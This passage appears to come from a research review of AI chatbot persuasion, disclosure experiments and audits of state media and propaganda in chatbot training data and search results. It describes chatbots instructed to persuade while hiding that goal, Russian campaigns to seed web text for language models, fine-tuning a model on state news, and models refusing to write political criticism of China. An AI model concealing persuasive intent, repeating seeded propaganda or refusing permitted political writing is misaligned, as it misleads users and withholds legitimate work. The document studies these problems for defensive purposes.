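People who know they are talking to an AI may still not know whether it favours a side or what its operator wants them to believe. If people believe assistants partly because they see no reason to suspect them, giving people a reason should make the same assistant less persuasive. Several experiments from 2026 tested this by changing only what people learned about the chatbot beforehand. They are the most direct evidence on whether people discount an AI as they would a partisan newspaper, although no participants were told that a government was behind the chatbot.

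### A warning that ChatGPT favours the other party

DiGiuseppe and Robison first asked Americans to choose between opposing statements on six subjects, such as whether rent control improves the supply of affordable housing and whether tax cuts pay for themselves. About 93 per cent of participants held, at least moderately firmly, at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject. Each of these people then discussed one of their misconceptions with ChatGPT over three rounds.

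Before the conversation, a randomly chosen quarter of participants saw only a waiting screen. Another quarter read that developers try to make AI systems balanced but that no system is perfectly neutral. The remaining half read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Republicans read about material from universities and progressive websites, and Democrats read about material from cable news and conservative websites.

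Half of the people who got this partisan warning also read about Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes ChatGPT. Republicans learned that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given money to help re-elect Joe Biden, and they saw a photograph of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and they saw a photograph of him with Trump. The facts and photographs were all genuine, and they were enough to present the same company to each party as an ally of the other.

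Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, by 0.93 after the shorter partisan warning, and by 0.86 after the stronger warning about Altman. The Altman warning therefore cut the change in belief by 28 per cent (uncertainty range 16 to 40 per cent). It also reduced the share of people who gave up the misconception entirely from 34.4 to 22.1 per cent.

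The warning that named no party changed the result by only 0.03 points. This fits the prediction that people discount a source more when they know which way it leans. But that warning also included a reassurance that developers work to reduce bias, so it may have failed because it gave people little reason to worry.

### How warned participants argued back

A participant who thinks ChatGPT is biased might stop paying attention to it or argue with it. DiGiuseppe and Robison searched the transcripts for both reactions. They measured effort by counting the words each person wrote. They then had another language model read pairs of transcripts and judge which person was more argumentative and, in a separate run, which was more dismissive.

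Each transcript went through about 30 of these comparisons for each quality. A statistical method called a Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the rating systems used for chess players, turned the judgements into scores. If two people have scores a and b, the model gives the probability that the judge picks the first as more argumentative:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Two people with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of winning the comparison. If the first person's score is 1 higher, her chance is about 73 per cent.

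People who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, and showed little sign of dismissing the chatbot or losing interest. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning, but their other results fit that explanation less well. They found no significant difference between strong and weak partisans, or between people more and less hostile to the other party. The warning also worked whether or not the misconception matched the position of the participant's own party, although people defending their party should resist most when its position is at stake.

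The judging model was also instructed to count demands for justification as argumentative. But a careful listener should demand justification once she can no longer take a source's word. The transcripts are therefore also compatible with ordinary discounting, in which people stop accepting bare assertions but remain open to evidence. Most of the persuasive effect remained despite the warning, which supports this reading.

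### Identity disclosure and intent disclosure

DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people that ChatGPT might be inadvertently biased. A government that uses an assistant for propaganda would be steering it deliberately. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested what happens when people learn of such steering. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot about one of 60 policies. Participants learned that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, but not who ran the campaign. The chatbot's instructions were to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal.

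The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of the chat page:

- The control group saw a plain chat window.
- The identity disclosure group first saw a card with the European Union's "AI generated" badge, and had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds. A banner then reminded them throughout the chat that they were talking to an AI.
- The intent disclosure group saw the same badge, along with a statement that the chatbot's goal was to change their opinion. The card named the position it would argue for, quoted its instructions and revealed that it had orders to hide its goal.

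Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale in the control group, by 13.1 points with the identity disclosure and by 6.3 points with the intent disclosure.

The similar results for the first two groups don't prove that the AI label has no effect, because an experiment can easily miss a small one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test. They decided in advance to treat any effect smaller than 3.7 points as practically equivalent to none, and the test ruled out an effect of 3.7 points or more in either direction. After adjusting for people's initial opinions, they estimated that the label raised persuasion by 0.06 points, with a range from −1.97 to 2.08, so it reduced the chatbot's influence by at most about a sixth.

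The label probably had so little effect because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Afterwards, 98 per cent of the control group said they had been talking to an AI chatbot, though nobody had told them so, and 29.5 per cent remembered a label they had never seen. An identity disclosure might matter more when people would otherwise think they were dealing with a human. In Ballot and colleagues' experiment, the AI persuaded people less when they knew it was an AI than when they thought it was human.

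People who received the intent disclosure were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, found the conversation more manipulative and said they had argued against the chatbot more in their heads. They didn't leave sooner, and they sent slightly more messages than the control group. They weren't noticeably angrier either. People who initially opposed the policy argued more than its supporters did, but the disclosure didn't significantly widen that difference.

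About 79 per cent of the intent disclosure group remembered the disclosure correctly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it reduced persuasion by 8.6 points among people who took it in, which would leave a persuasive effect of only 4 or 5 points.

This result also qualifies the explanation that assistants persuade by supplying information. The chatbot made an average of about eight checkable claims per conversation. Its software had no record of which notice a participant had read, so it could not have deliberately argued less well for people who knew its goal. Its facts seem to have been less persuasive when people knew why it had chosen them.

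However, the card revealed several things, so a participant might have become suspicious because the chatbot was trying to persuade her or because it had been told to hide this. The second reason wouldn't apply to a government that openly stated its purpose.

### How much persuasion survives

Another pair of experiments suggests that a general warning can make people more resistant to a chatbot's persuasion, even if they don't know that chatbot's instructions. For *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot that was trying to change their views. Some first read a short warning that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that such models may present information selectively. The warnings reduced the change in people's views by about 48 per cent. In the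 second experiment, also telling some participants which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference.

This result is only weak evidence against the prediction that naming the direction of a bias increases discounting. These participants would have learned the direction from the chatbot's first message anyway, and the difference between the two warnings was too uncertain to rule out a moderate effect.

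| Experiment | What participants learned | Share of the effect that remained | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT leans towards the other party | 72% | 60–84% |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot is an AI | About 100% | 84–117% |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot has orders to change their opinion | 50% | 27–65% |
| Orchinik and Rand | AI can be told to persuade | 52% | 41–63% |

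The ranges for Rauchfleisch and Jungherr are their estimates divided by the control group's 12.6 points, and they don't account for the uncertainty in that figure. Revealing an intention to persuade may reduce an assistant's influence more than revealing a political leaning does, as the table suggests, but the ranges overlap slightly and the experiments differ in ways that make the percentages hard to compare.

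One difference is how the researchers chose participants' topics. DiGiuseppe and Robison gave people a topic only if they had just expressed at least moderate agreement with a misconception. Some of those people would have happened to answer more firmly than usual, and would have given a milder answer the second time even without a conversation. If this accounted for 0.3 of the 1.20 points, for example, the chatbot would have caused a change of only 0.9 points, and the warning's reduction of 0.34 points would be 38 per cent of the chatbot's influence rather than 28 per cent. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr assigned policies at random, so their figures don't have this problem.

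However, they chose policies on which an earlier chatbot had been especially persuasive. Their British participants also talked to a newer model that was instructed to rely on facts, while the American experiment didn't prescribe a strategy for ChatGPT. A warning may weaken a strategy that relies on facts more or less than one that relies on tone.

Orchinik and Rand's percentage depends on how they combined their results. When they averaged the effects in points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced the change in views by 2.1 points. The average change without a warning was 8.4 points, so this would be a reduction of only about a quarter. The two averages weight the topics differently, and the 8.4 figure is very uncertain.

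Despite these reservations, people do discount an AI when they have a reason to. In the British experiment, hiding the chatbot's purpose doubled its influence, but the chatbot still moved opinions by 6.3 points among people who had read its instructions. A government that ran an openly partisan assistant could therefore expect to persuade some users with the assistant's arguments alone.

### What European law makes a chatbot disclose

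European rules on chatbots mostly require the kind of disclosure that had no effect in the British experiment. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, it imposes transparency duties in four areas:

- AI systems that interact with people
- systems that generate or manipulate content
- emotion recognition and biometric categorisation
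- deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest

Chatbot providers must design their systems so that users know they are dealing with AI. SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026) describes the aim as helping people recognise AI and so reducing the risk of deception and manipulation. That aim makes sense for a fake video or a chatbot posing as a human, but users of an openly artificial assistant already know it is AI.

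The EU's regulation on political advertising comes closer to what a user would need. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain, it requires political advertisements to carry a notice that they are advertisements and to name their sponsor. If an advertiser uses personal data to choose who sees an advertisement, recipients must also learn the main criteria and the logic behind them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest the regulation as a model for rules on AI chatbots, which it doesn't cover.

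Suppose a foreign ministry secretly pays a company to run a news assistant that favours the ministry's side in a border dispute. From the notice required by Article 50, users would learn that they were talking to an AI, but not who had paid for it or what its instructions were. A rule modelled on the advertising regulation would add the ministry's name. An intent disclosure would add the position the assistant was instructed to promote, but users would learn little about the ministry unless the disclosure also named it.

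These notices depend on someone reporting the truth. A ministry willing to pay in secret would probably also hide behind another company, which is one reason Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Disclosure is even harder when the slant comes from state media in the training text. The provider may have no sponsor to name and no instruction to reveal, and may not know that the slant exists.

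Without disclosures, users are unlikely to spot the influence themselves. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that only 22.3 per cent of participants noticed any bias or promotion when a chatbot actively pushed certain products, and 14.6 per cent when it concealed its intent. Explicit labels raised the detection rate to 39.9 per cent, so most people still noticed nothing. A legally required notice could therefore fail because of its design, as Twitter's small grey tags for state media seem to have done. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's ten-second card was much harder to miss.

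### Assistants with a named country

People could also discount an assistant because of where it comes from. In April 2026, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst had 403 Americans debate a chatbot supposedly from either an American or a Chinese company (*The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin*, 2026). The chatbot was called DiscoveryAI in the American version and ZhengheAI in the Chinese version, but everyone talked to the same OpenAI model. It argued against each person's view on either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid.

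Opinions moved by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, with no significant difference between the chatbot's supposed countries of origin. Before the conversation, participants had less confidence in the supposedly Chinese chatbot's good intentions and integrity, but not in its competence. People usually react to state sources in the same way, but in this experiment the doubt didn't noticeably affect persuasion. Participants were polite to both versions, and disparaged the chatbot or its origin in only 10 of 1,209 messages.

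Liu and colleagues also used an equivalence test, but their published figures imply that it could rule out only differences larger than about 5 points, or half of the average change in opinion. A discount of 28 per cent, like the one DiGiuseppe and Robison found, would be about 3 points, too small for the test to rule out. The experiment therefore shows that a Chinese name doesn't come close to cancelling an assistant's influence, but a moderate discount remains possible.

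Participants also had little reason to discount arguments on these topics. A Chinese company has no obvious interest in whether Americans think social media makes people stupid, so a participant could distrust China and still judge the arguments on their merits. Liu and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment on topics where Chinese and American interests conflict, such as Taiwan or trade.

An American could also think of ZhengheAI as an ordinary Chinese business that the state doesn't control. Its introduction described it as a state-of-the-art model and didn't mention the Chinese government. No known experiment has tested whether people believe an assistant less after being told that a state owns it or chooses its answers.

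The audience's nationality probably matters as well. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had used both Chinese and foreign AI products. Respondents rated their trust in the Chinese model DeepSeek and in ChatGPT from 1 to 5, and the study compared the ratings at low and high levels of trust in government.

| Type of trust | Trust in government | DeepSeek | ChatGPT |
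|---|---|---|---|
| Competence and reliability | Low | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Competence and reliability | High | 3.81 | 3.62 |
| Emotional trust | Low | 3.20 | 3.11 |
| Emotional trust | High | 3.68 | 3.25 |

People with high trust in government trusted both models more, and the increase was larger for DeepSeek. For them, a connection with China seems to be an advantage, much as state television's name is for many of Putin's supporters. The survey measured stated trust, not persuasion, and its sample was mostly young students. It also can't show that trust in government caused the preference for DeepSeek.

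Chinese users may also choose an assistant according to which government they want to keep their data from. A graduate student interviewed in Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* normally used DeepSeek because ChatGPT might pass her data to the American government. But she preferred ChatGPT when complaining about her university, so that the Chinese government wouldn't find out. She associated each assistant with a government, but worried about what that government might learn from her rather than what it might make her believe. Someone with these privacy concerns could still accept a Chinese assistant's account of Chinese history.

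### Assistants and party conflict

In the United States, political leaders are already giving people reasons to discount assistants. DiGiuseppe and Robison describe accusations of bias from both the right and the left. In 2023, Elon Musk complained of bias in AI and called for an alternative named "TruthGPT". He has blamed AI's left-wing bias on "woke" training data. Trump issued an order against "woke AI" in July 2025, and by December the government was planning to make companies measure political bias in the models they sell it. Prominent Democrats have focused more on racial and gender bias. QuitGPT, a left-wing campaign against ChatGPT, was partly a response to growing political donations by AI companies and their executives.

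Pressure on developers could also reduce trust by changing the products. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* warns that making chatbots more conservative to please the administration would fundamentally undermine trust in them. Users would then have good reason to be suspicious, even if they had dismissed earlier accusations of bias as partisan rhetoric.

Some evidence suggests that particular assistants are acquiring partisan reputations. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, analysed about 1.67 million requests for fact-checks on the social network X between February and September 2025. People who asked Musk's chatbot Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of a rival, Perplexity. The researchers also showed fact-checks to 1,592 Americans. Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to Grok's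 fact-checks when they knew that Grok had written them, but naming Perplexity produced no such split. So an assistant's name can affect belief as a newspaper's name does, at least when its owner is a famous partisan.

But a partisan reputation doesn't always make much difference. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans check news headlines with a left-leaning or right-leaning chatbot. Participants weren't told which way the chatbot leaned, but they saw examples of its sources, such as *The Guardian* or Breitbart, and most recognised its politics. In the first experiment, trust in a headline rose by 0.93 points on a five-point scale when the chatbot correctly called it true, and fell by 0.78 when the chatbot correctly called it false. These changes were similar whether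 or not the chatbot shared the participant's politics.

The clearest exception in that experiment was that a chatbot participants saw as politically distant had less effect when it vouched for a true headline that favoured the other side. This fits the theory of discounting. To a conservative, a left-leaning chatbot's endorsement of good news for Democrats is as predictable as the *New York Times* endorsing Al Gore, so she has reason to discount it. By the same logic, she should also discount the chatbot when it calls good news for Republicans false, but He and colleagues found no sign of this.

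A known leaning may have hurt their chatbots less than it hurt ChatGPT in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment because the chatbots cited at least three sources and, where possible, independent fact-checkers, so participants could judge a verdict by its evidence. Participants also weren't explicitly warned that the chatbot might be biased against them. People may be less suspicious when they infer an assistant's politics from a list of newspapers than when they read that its maker supports the other party.

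People will probably discount assistants more if the accusations continue, since one paragraph reduced ChatGPT's influence on people who mostly had no firm opinion about its politics. But people may also choose assistants that share their politics. When He and colleagues let participants choose, 88.8 per cent of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2 per cent of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. People who use only an assistant they consider friendly have little reason to discount it, even if they distrust the others. An assistant that favours one party would then persuade few of that party's opponents but could meet less resistance among its supporters.

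Repetition could weaken or sustain a warning's effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a disclosure may lose its effect as people get used to it. The effect of a warning might also fade within weeks, as the effect of *Pravda*'s name did for the Yale students. Repeated attacks from party leaders would keep people suspicious, and the attacks could work even if they were inaccurate. DiGiuseppe and Robison reduced the same chatbot's influence by telling Republicans that it leaned left and Democrats that it leaned right.

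Suspicion of this kind might therefore give little protection against foreign propaganda. An American who thinks ChatGPT favours Democrats has a reason to doubt what it tells her about tax cuts, but no particular reason to doubt its account of a border dispute between two other countries, even if that account came from one side's state media.

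## Audits of what assistants say about governments and parties

A slanted answer supports the argument about laundering only if the slant comes from a state or a party and the answer hides that origin. Researchers look for such cases by examining training text and by asking assistants a fixed set of questions.

### State news in the training text

Developers rarely publish their training text, so Waight and colleagues began their six studies with CulturaX, an open collection of web pages for training language models. They compared its roughly 190 million Chinese-language pages with their own collection of state-coordinated media. They counted a page as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with an article that human readers would generally suspect copying. More than 3.1 million pages (1.64 per cent) matched. Among pages that mentioned a political leader or institution, 3 to 24 per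 cent matched, depending on the search term. Pages about football and the weather matched about as often as the average page.

Only 12 per cent of the matching pages came from a known government or news website. Most of the text had therefore already been separated from its official source on the web before any developer collected it.

The study also reports that matching pages were 41 times as common as pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia. That comparison includes copies of the state's articles but not copies of Wikipedia's. When the researchers searched for text overlapping with Wikipedia's as well, the ratio was 12.

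To find out whether commercial models had been trained on such text, they chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. The phrases were probably in the models' training data, but a model that can reproduce a slogan won't necessarily favour the government in its other answers.

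The researchers tested that by further training a small model, Meta's Llama 2, which had seen very little Chinese text. After it was trained on 6,400 scripted news articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's nearly 80 per cent of the time. Unscripted articles from state-controlled outlets and a sample of other Chinese web pages also made its answers more favourable, but by less, so part of the effect comes from Chinese-language text in general.

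Training on 64,000 documents of each kind led to different answers about whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the one trained on general web pages answered that it was. The model trained on unscripted news answered that it was not, describing the political system as a hybrid, while the one trained on scripted news described China as a democracy. The experiment may exaggerate what happens in commercial models, because the last text a model is trained on probably influences it most, and here that was the state's text.

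### The same question in Chinese and in English

Because researchers can't retrain ChatGPT without Chinese state media to measure the effect, Waight and colleagues checked commercial models for the pattern seen in Llama 2, which scripted news had affected most strongly when the questions were in Chinese. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English and translated the answers so that readers couldn't tell which language each had come from. Nine research assistants then chose the answer in each pair that was more favourable to its subject. For questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese-language version 75.3 per cent of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8 per cent, close to chance.

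The researchers repeated the test on more models with a language model as the judge.

| Model | Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

These figures show how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, but not by how much. A pair counts the same whether the Chinese answer used one warmer adjective or denied that China is an autocracy. The comparison also can't show which answer was closer to the truth, since English-language writing about China has its own slants.

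Chinese speakers might also write more warmly about China for reasons unrelated to the state. To test whether the pattern follows state control, the researchers chose 37 countries, each with at least 70 per cent of the world's speakers of its national language. They asked four models about 134 questions on each country, in that language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable to those in power than the English one. For countries with a free press, the two answers hardly differed, or the one in the national language was more critical.

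Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, and a model might give blander, and so less critical, answers in a language it handles badly. If so, it should also be less critical of other countries in that language, but the researchers found no such trend when they asked about the United States and China.

Censorship may cause part of the pattern. A government that removes criticism from the web makes the remaining text more favourable to itself without having to write any. An assistant trained on this text would have no state source to name, so even perfect labelling of state sources wouldn't warn its users.

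Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive alone. They also think they have undercounted state influence, since they traced only some of the text that the Chinese government shapes. Developers could remove the difference between languages, for example by translating every question into English before answering it, but that would hide the evidence of state influence without necessarily removing the influence.

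The published audits used models from 2023 and 2024, which the companies have since largely retired. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the team's article in Good Authority, therefore repeats the work on newer models, including GPT-5.5. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers across 38 countries, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. The correlation measures the consistency of the pattern, not the strength of the slant. Every model the team tested was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

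The newer models also completed far more of the state media phrases. This is weaker evidence of growing state influence than it seems, because larger models tend to memorise more text of every kind.

### State media from 136 countries

Li and colleagues searched FineWeb, another open collection of training text, for state media websites and found 118 million articles in 114 languages. Among English-language state media pages, the share from outlets whose editorial line a government controls rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025.

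State media of all kinds fell from 0.36 per cent of English pages in 2013 to 0.19 per cent in 2025. Multiplying these figures by controlled outlets' share of state media shows that those outlets rose only from about 0.14 to 0.18 per cent of all English pages, while independent public broadcasters fell from about 0.22 to 0.01 per cent. Li and colleagues attribute the recent part of this change to publishers that blocked web crawlers. Blocking may protect the work of broadcasters like the BBC from AI companies, but it also leaves government-controlled outlets with a larger share of the state media that models learn from.

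The 93 per cent figure depends partly on how the researchers classified outlets. They applied 2025 labels to every year, and those labels count Voice of America and other broadcasters funded by the US government as controlled. With 2022 labels, the share rose from 33 to 82 per cent.

State outlets supply a much larger share of pages in languages with little other writing online, including 17.8 per cent of Uyghur pages and 7.8 per cent of Belarusian ones. Governments control the outlets behind more than half of those pages. The figure for Chinese is only 0.2 per cent, far below the 1.64 per cent that Waight and colleagues found, probably mainly because Li and colleagues counted only the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues also counted copies elsewhere. Known government and news sites supplied 12 per cent of the material Waight and colleagues found, which is also about 0.2 per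 cent of the total.

The dataset also allowed a test of retrieval, in which an assistant reads web pages before answering. Li and colleagues asked four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, using the languages of the rival claimants. When a model could read only the state media of the country whose language the question was in, its answers moved towards that country's claim, especially if the articles were in English. Russian outlets, for instance, write in English that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian outlets write that Russia annexed it. The researchers can't tell whether this is because state outlets press their country's claim more strongly to foreign readers or because English text influences the models more.

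When the models had access to state media from all the claimants, their answers were more consistent across languages but agreed less with Wikipedia, the study's measure of accuracy. The test used older models, the newest from 2024, and made them choose one country. An assistant in everyday use can search beyond a single government's outlets and might reply that the territory is disputed.

### The Pravda network

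Governments can also publish material specifically for assistants to find. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, reposts material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a research group, found the sites so awkward to use that it doubted they were meant for people. It coined the term "LLM grooming" for mass-producing false stories to influence language models.

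In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported how ten chatbots handled 15 false claims from the pro-Russian Pravda network. According to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*, the chatbots repeated the claims in about 34 per cent of responses, debunked them in 48 per cent and gave no real answer in the rest.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute NewsGuard's result. They object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of questions, and that it counted some answers as repeating a claim although the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. In April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok and collected 416 answers. Only 5 per cent supported a false claim, and 8 per cent linked to a Pravda site.

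All 34 answers with such links came from ten questions about obscure details. The 96 answers to three questions about well-known falsehoods contained none. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite the network because reliable sources barely cover some subjects (data voids), not because Russia has successfully groomed the models.

The links are evidence of what chatbots find on the web, but they provide little evidence about training. A model that learned a claim in training could repeat it without linking to anything. NewsGuard's position is also less different than it looks. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) mentions training data in its headline, but the NewsGuard statement it quotes refers to "retrieved data".

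A propagandist can also fill a data void deliberately, or create one by inventing an event that nobody else reports. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that some voids may be artificial. The main disagreement is therefore about how often users encounter such material, and estimates of that depend heavily on which questions researchers ask.

| Audit | Subject of the questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
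| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims from the Pravda network | 34% of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions, from well-known claims to obscure ones | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, 2026 | 50 claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation | 17% could help to spread the claim |
| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Claims that mainstream outlets hardly cover | 20% (Claude) and 34% (Mistral) presented the claim as true |

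The audits that asked about the least-known claims produced the highest figures. Two broader tests from 2026 found fewer problems. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots handled 30 questions based on recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods "surprisingly well". Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that German journalists found chatbots cited the Pravda network in response to only two of 30 questions.

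### Answers that name the state and answers that don't

Users can still discount a state's claim if the assistant tells them whose claim it is. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index, is one of the few audits to record whether assistants do so. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about false or contested claims from pro-Kremlin sites. Both models repeated the claim in about 70 per cent of their answers but differed greatly in what they added.

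One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defence and added that every report it had found came from Russian state media. Someone who distrusts the ministry could discount the claim as easily as if they had heard it on a Russian broadcast. Mistral stated as fact that Russia had taken the village, though it named the ministry as its source. When asked the same question eight times, Mistral gave answers ranging from that one to saying there was no evidence for the claim, so whether a user received a warning depended partly on chance.

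Among answers that repeated a claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60 per cent and Mistral in 20 per cent. Claude presented it as true in 28 per cent and Mistral in 48 per cent. Multiplying the 28 and 48 per cent by the share of all answers that repeated a claim, roughly 70 per cent, gives the percentages in the table above.

Demos, a British think tank, tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenary group. According to Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, a Latvian news report, 17 per cent of the answers could help to spread the claims, 31 per cent discussed the subject without revealing that the information came from a sanctioned source, and 52 per cent rejected or rebutted the claims. OpenAI replied that its tested model was no longer in use and had been available only to developers, never in ChatGPT.

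In *AI Manipulation*, Miller writes that the method he and his Demos colleagues were studying works "on the live web, right now, without touching the model at all". The method borrows from the commercial practice of making web pages more likely to appear in AI answers.

Assistants also cite official state outlets openly. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check* reports an audit by the company Forum AI in which about 15 per cent of chatbot answers, and 35 per cent of those about foreign policy, cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet. Claude cited *Global Times* when asked what form of government the United States has. Readers can tell from such a citation that the source is a state outlet only if they recognise the name, and the Twitter experiment found that few Americans have heard of *Global Times*.

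Blocking known propaganda sites would have a limited effect. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) used trained readers to label 2,183 search results in nine languages. A blocklist missed most of the results that supported Russian propaganda narratives, because mainstream sites also carried those narratives. GDI found that an exclusion list of 191 sites removed almost all of those sites from Claude's searches, but the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed. It was 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 of 34 in the other, a sample too small to rule out an effect.

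Developers have the same difficulty with training text. *TildeOpen LLM* reports that its developers blocked known propaganda sites but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. They then removed whole groups of documents about subjects such as geopolitics, history and war, which made up about 5 per cent of the Russian total. This must also have removed honest writing on those subjects.

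### Accident, seeding and direct control

The effects that Waight and colleagues measured were probably unintended. In Good Authority, the team writes that it has no evidence that governments have tried to influence language models, though it expects them to try in future. Lawfare similarly distinguishes models that pick up widely copied stories by accident from campaigns that set out to corrupt models.

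Some evidence suggests that Russia has such plans. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises leaked documents that Bloomberg obtained from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The documents describe imitation Wikipedias and, for Germany, more than 200,000 web pages with monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. They are evidence of intent rather than success, and Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

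It can be hard to tell whether a state deliberately planted a claim that an assistant repeats. Lautman reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude coloured Crimea as Russian when a software engineer asked them for maps of Ukraine, partly because a widely used map database lists Russia as sovereign there. She considers this part of Russia's campaign, but a database that simply recorded who controls each territory would contain the same entry.

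A developer can influence answers far more directly, and a government can do so through the developer. Waight and colleagues compared the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, and DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China for 99 per cent of the questions, in both languages. Messing repeated the comparison with nine models in 2026, and R1's successor, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was the most favourable in both languages. The Chinese government regulates DeepSeek, but Chinese training text may also contribute to these results, so they don't measure the effect of government control alone.

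In May 2025, xAI acknowledged a change to Grok's software that steered the chatbot towards South Africa's racial politics, and called the change unauthorised. Grok's fixation on one topic was easy to spot, and DeepSeek's close alignment with the Chinese government made world news when the company released R1 in January 2025. Researchers had to compare translated pairs of answers to find that ChatGPT and Claude respond differently in Chinese and English. The known cases of direct control may therefore be the clumsy ones, and they can't show how often developers have made subtler changes.

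DeepSeek is also a poor example of laundering, because anyone who knows the company is Chinese can discount what its model writes about China. ChatGPT's answers in Chinese are a better example, since a Chinese speaker who distrusts the Chinese government may see an American product as independent of it.

A developer's caution can also favour a government, even when the assistant repeats nothing the government wrote. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on tests by Meta's Oversight Board, in which testers in Australia asked ten models to write political criticism. On average, the models refused 34 per cent of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws, such as China and Thailand, and 14 per cent about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Two models refused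 nothing, so developers can avoid the problem. Unlike a slanted answer, a refusal lets the user see that the assistant has withheld something.

### Leanings towards parties

Audits of party politics mostly find that assistants lean left, but they rarely trace this to a party. *Researchers*, a 2026 press release from the University of Copenhagen, describes tests of models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families in February and March of that year. The researchers gave the models questionnaires that Danish newspapers and broadcasters use to match voters with candidates. All the models came out at the centre or left of it, and the researchers cite similar findings from Germany, Norway and the Netherlands.

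They then asked chatbots to recommend a party to fictitious voters, whose opinions they had copied from real candidates' answers. The chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some never gave the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as their first choice. Liberal Alliance is on the economic right, so left-wing bias alone doesn't explain the pattern. The chatbots may favour parties with distinctive positions, or their training text may contain little about Danish politics, since most of it is in English.

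A questionnaire also forces a model to take positions that it might avoid in conversation. The recommendations are closer to real use, but the researchers gave the models no extra background information. An assistant that searched the web for the parties' current programmes might choose differently.

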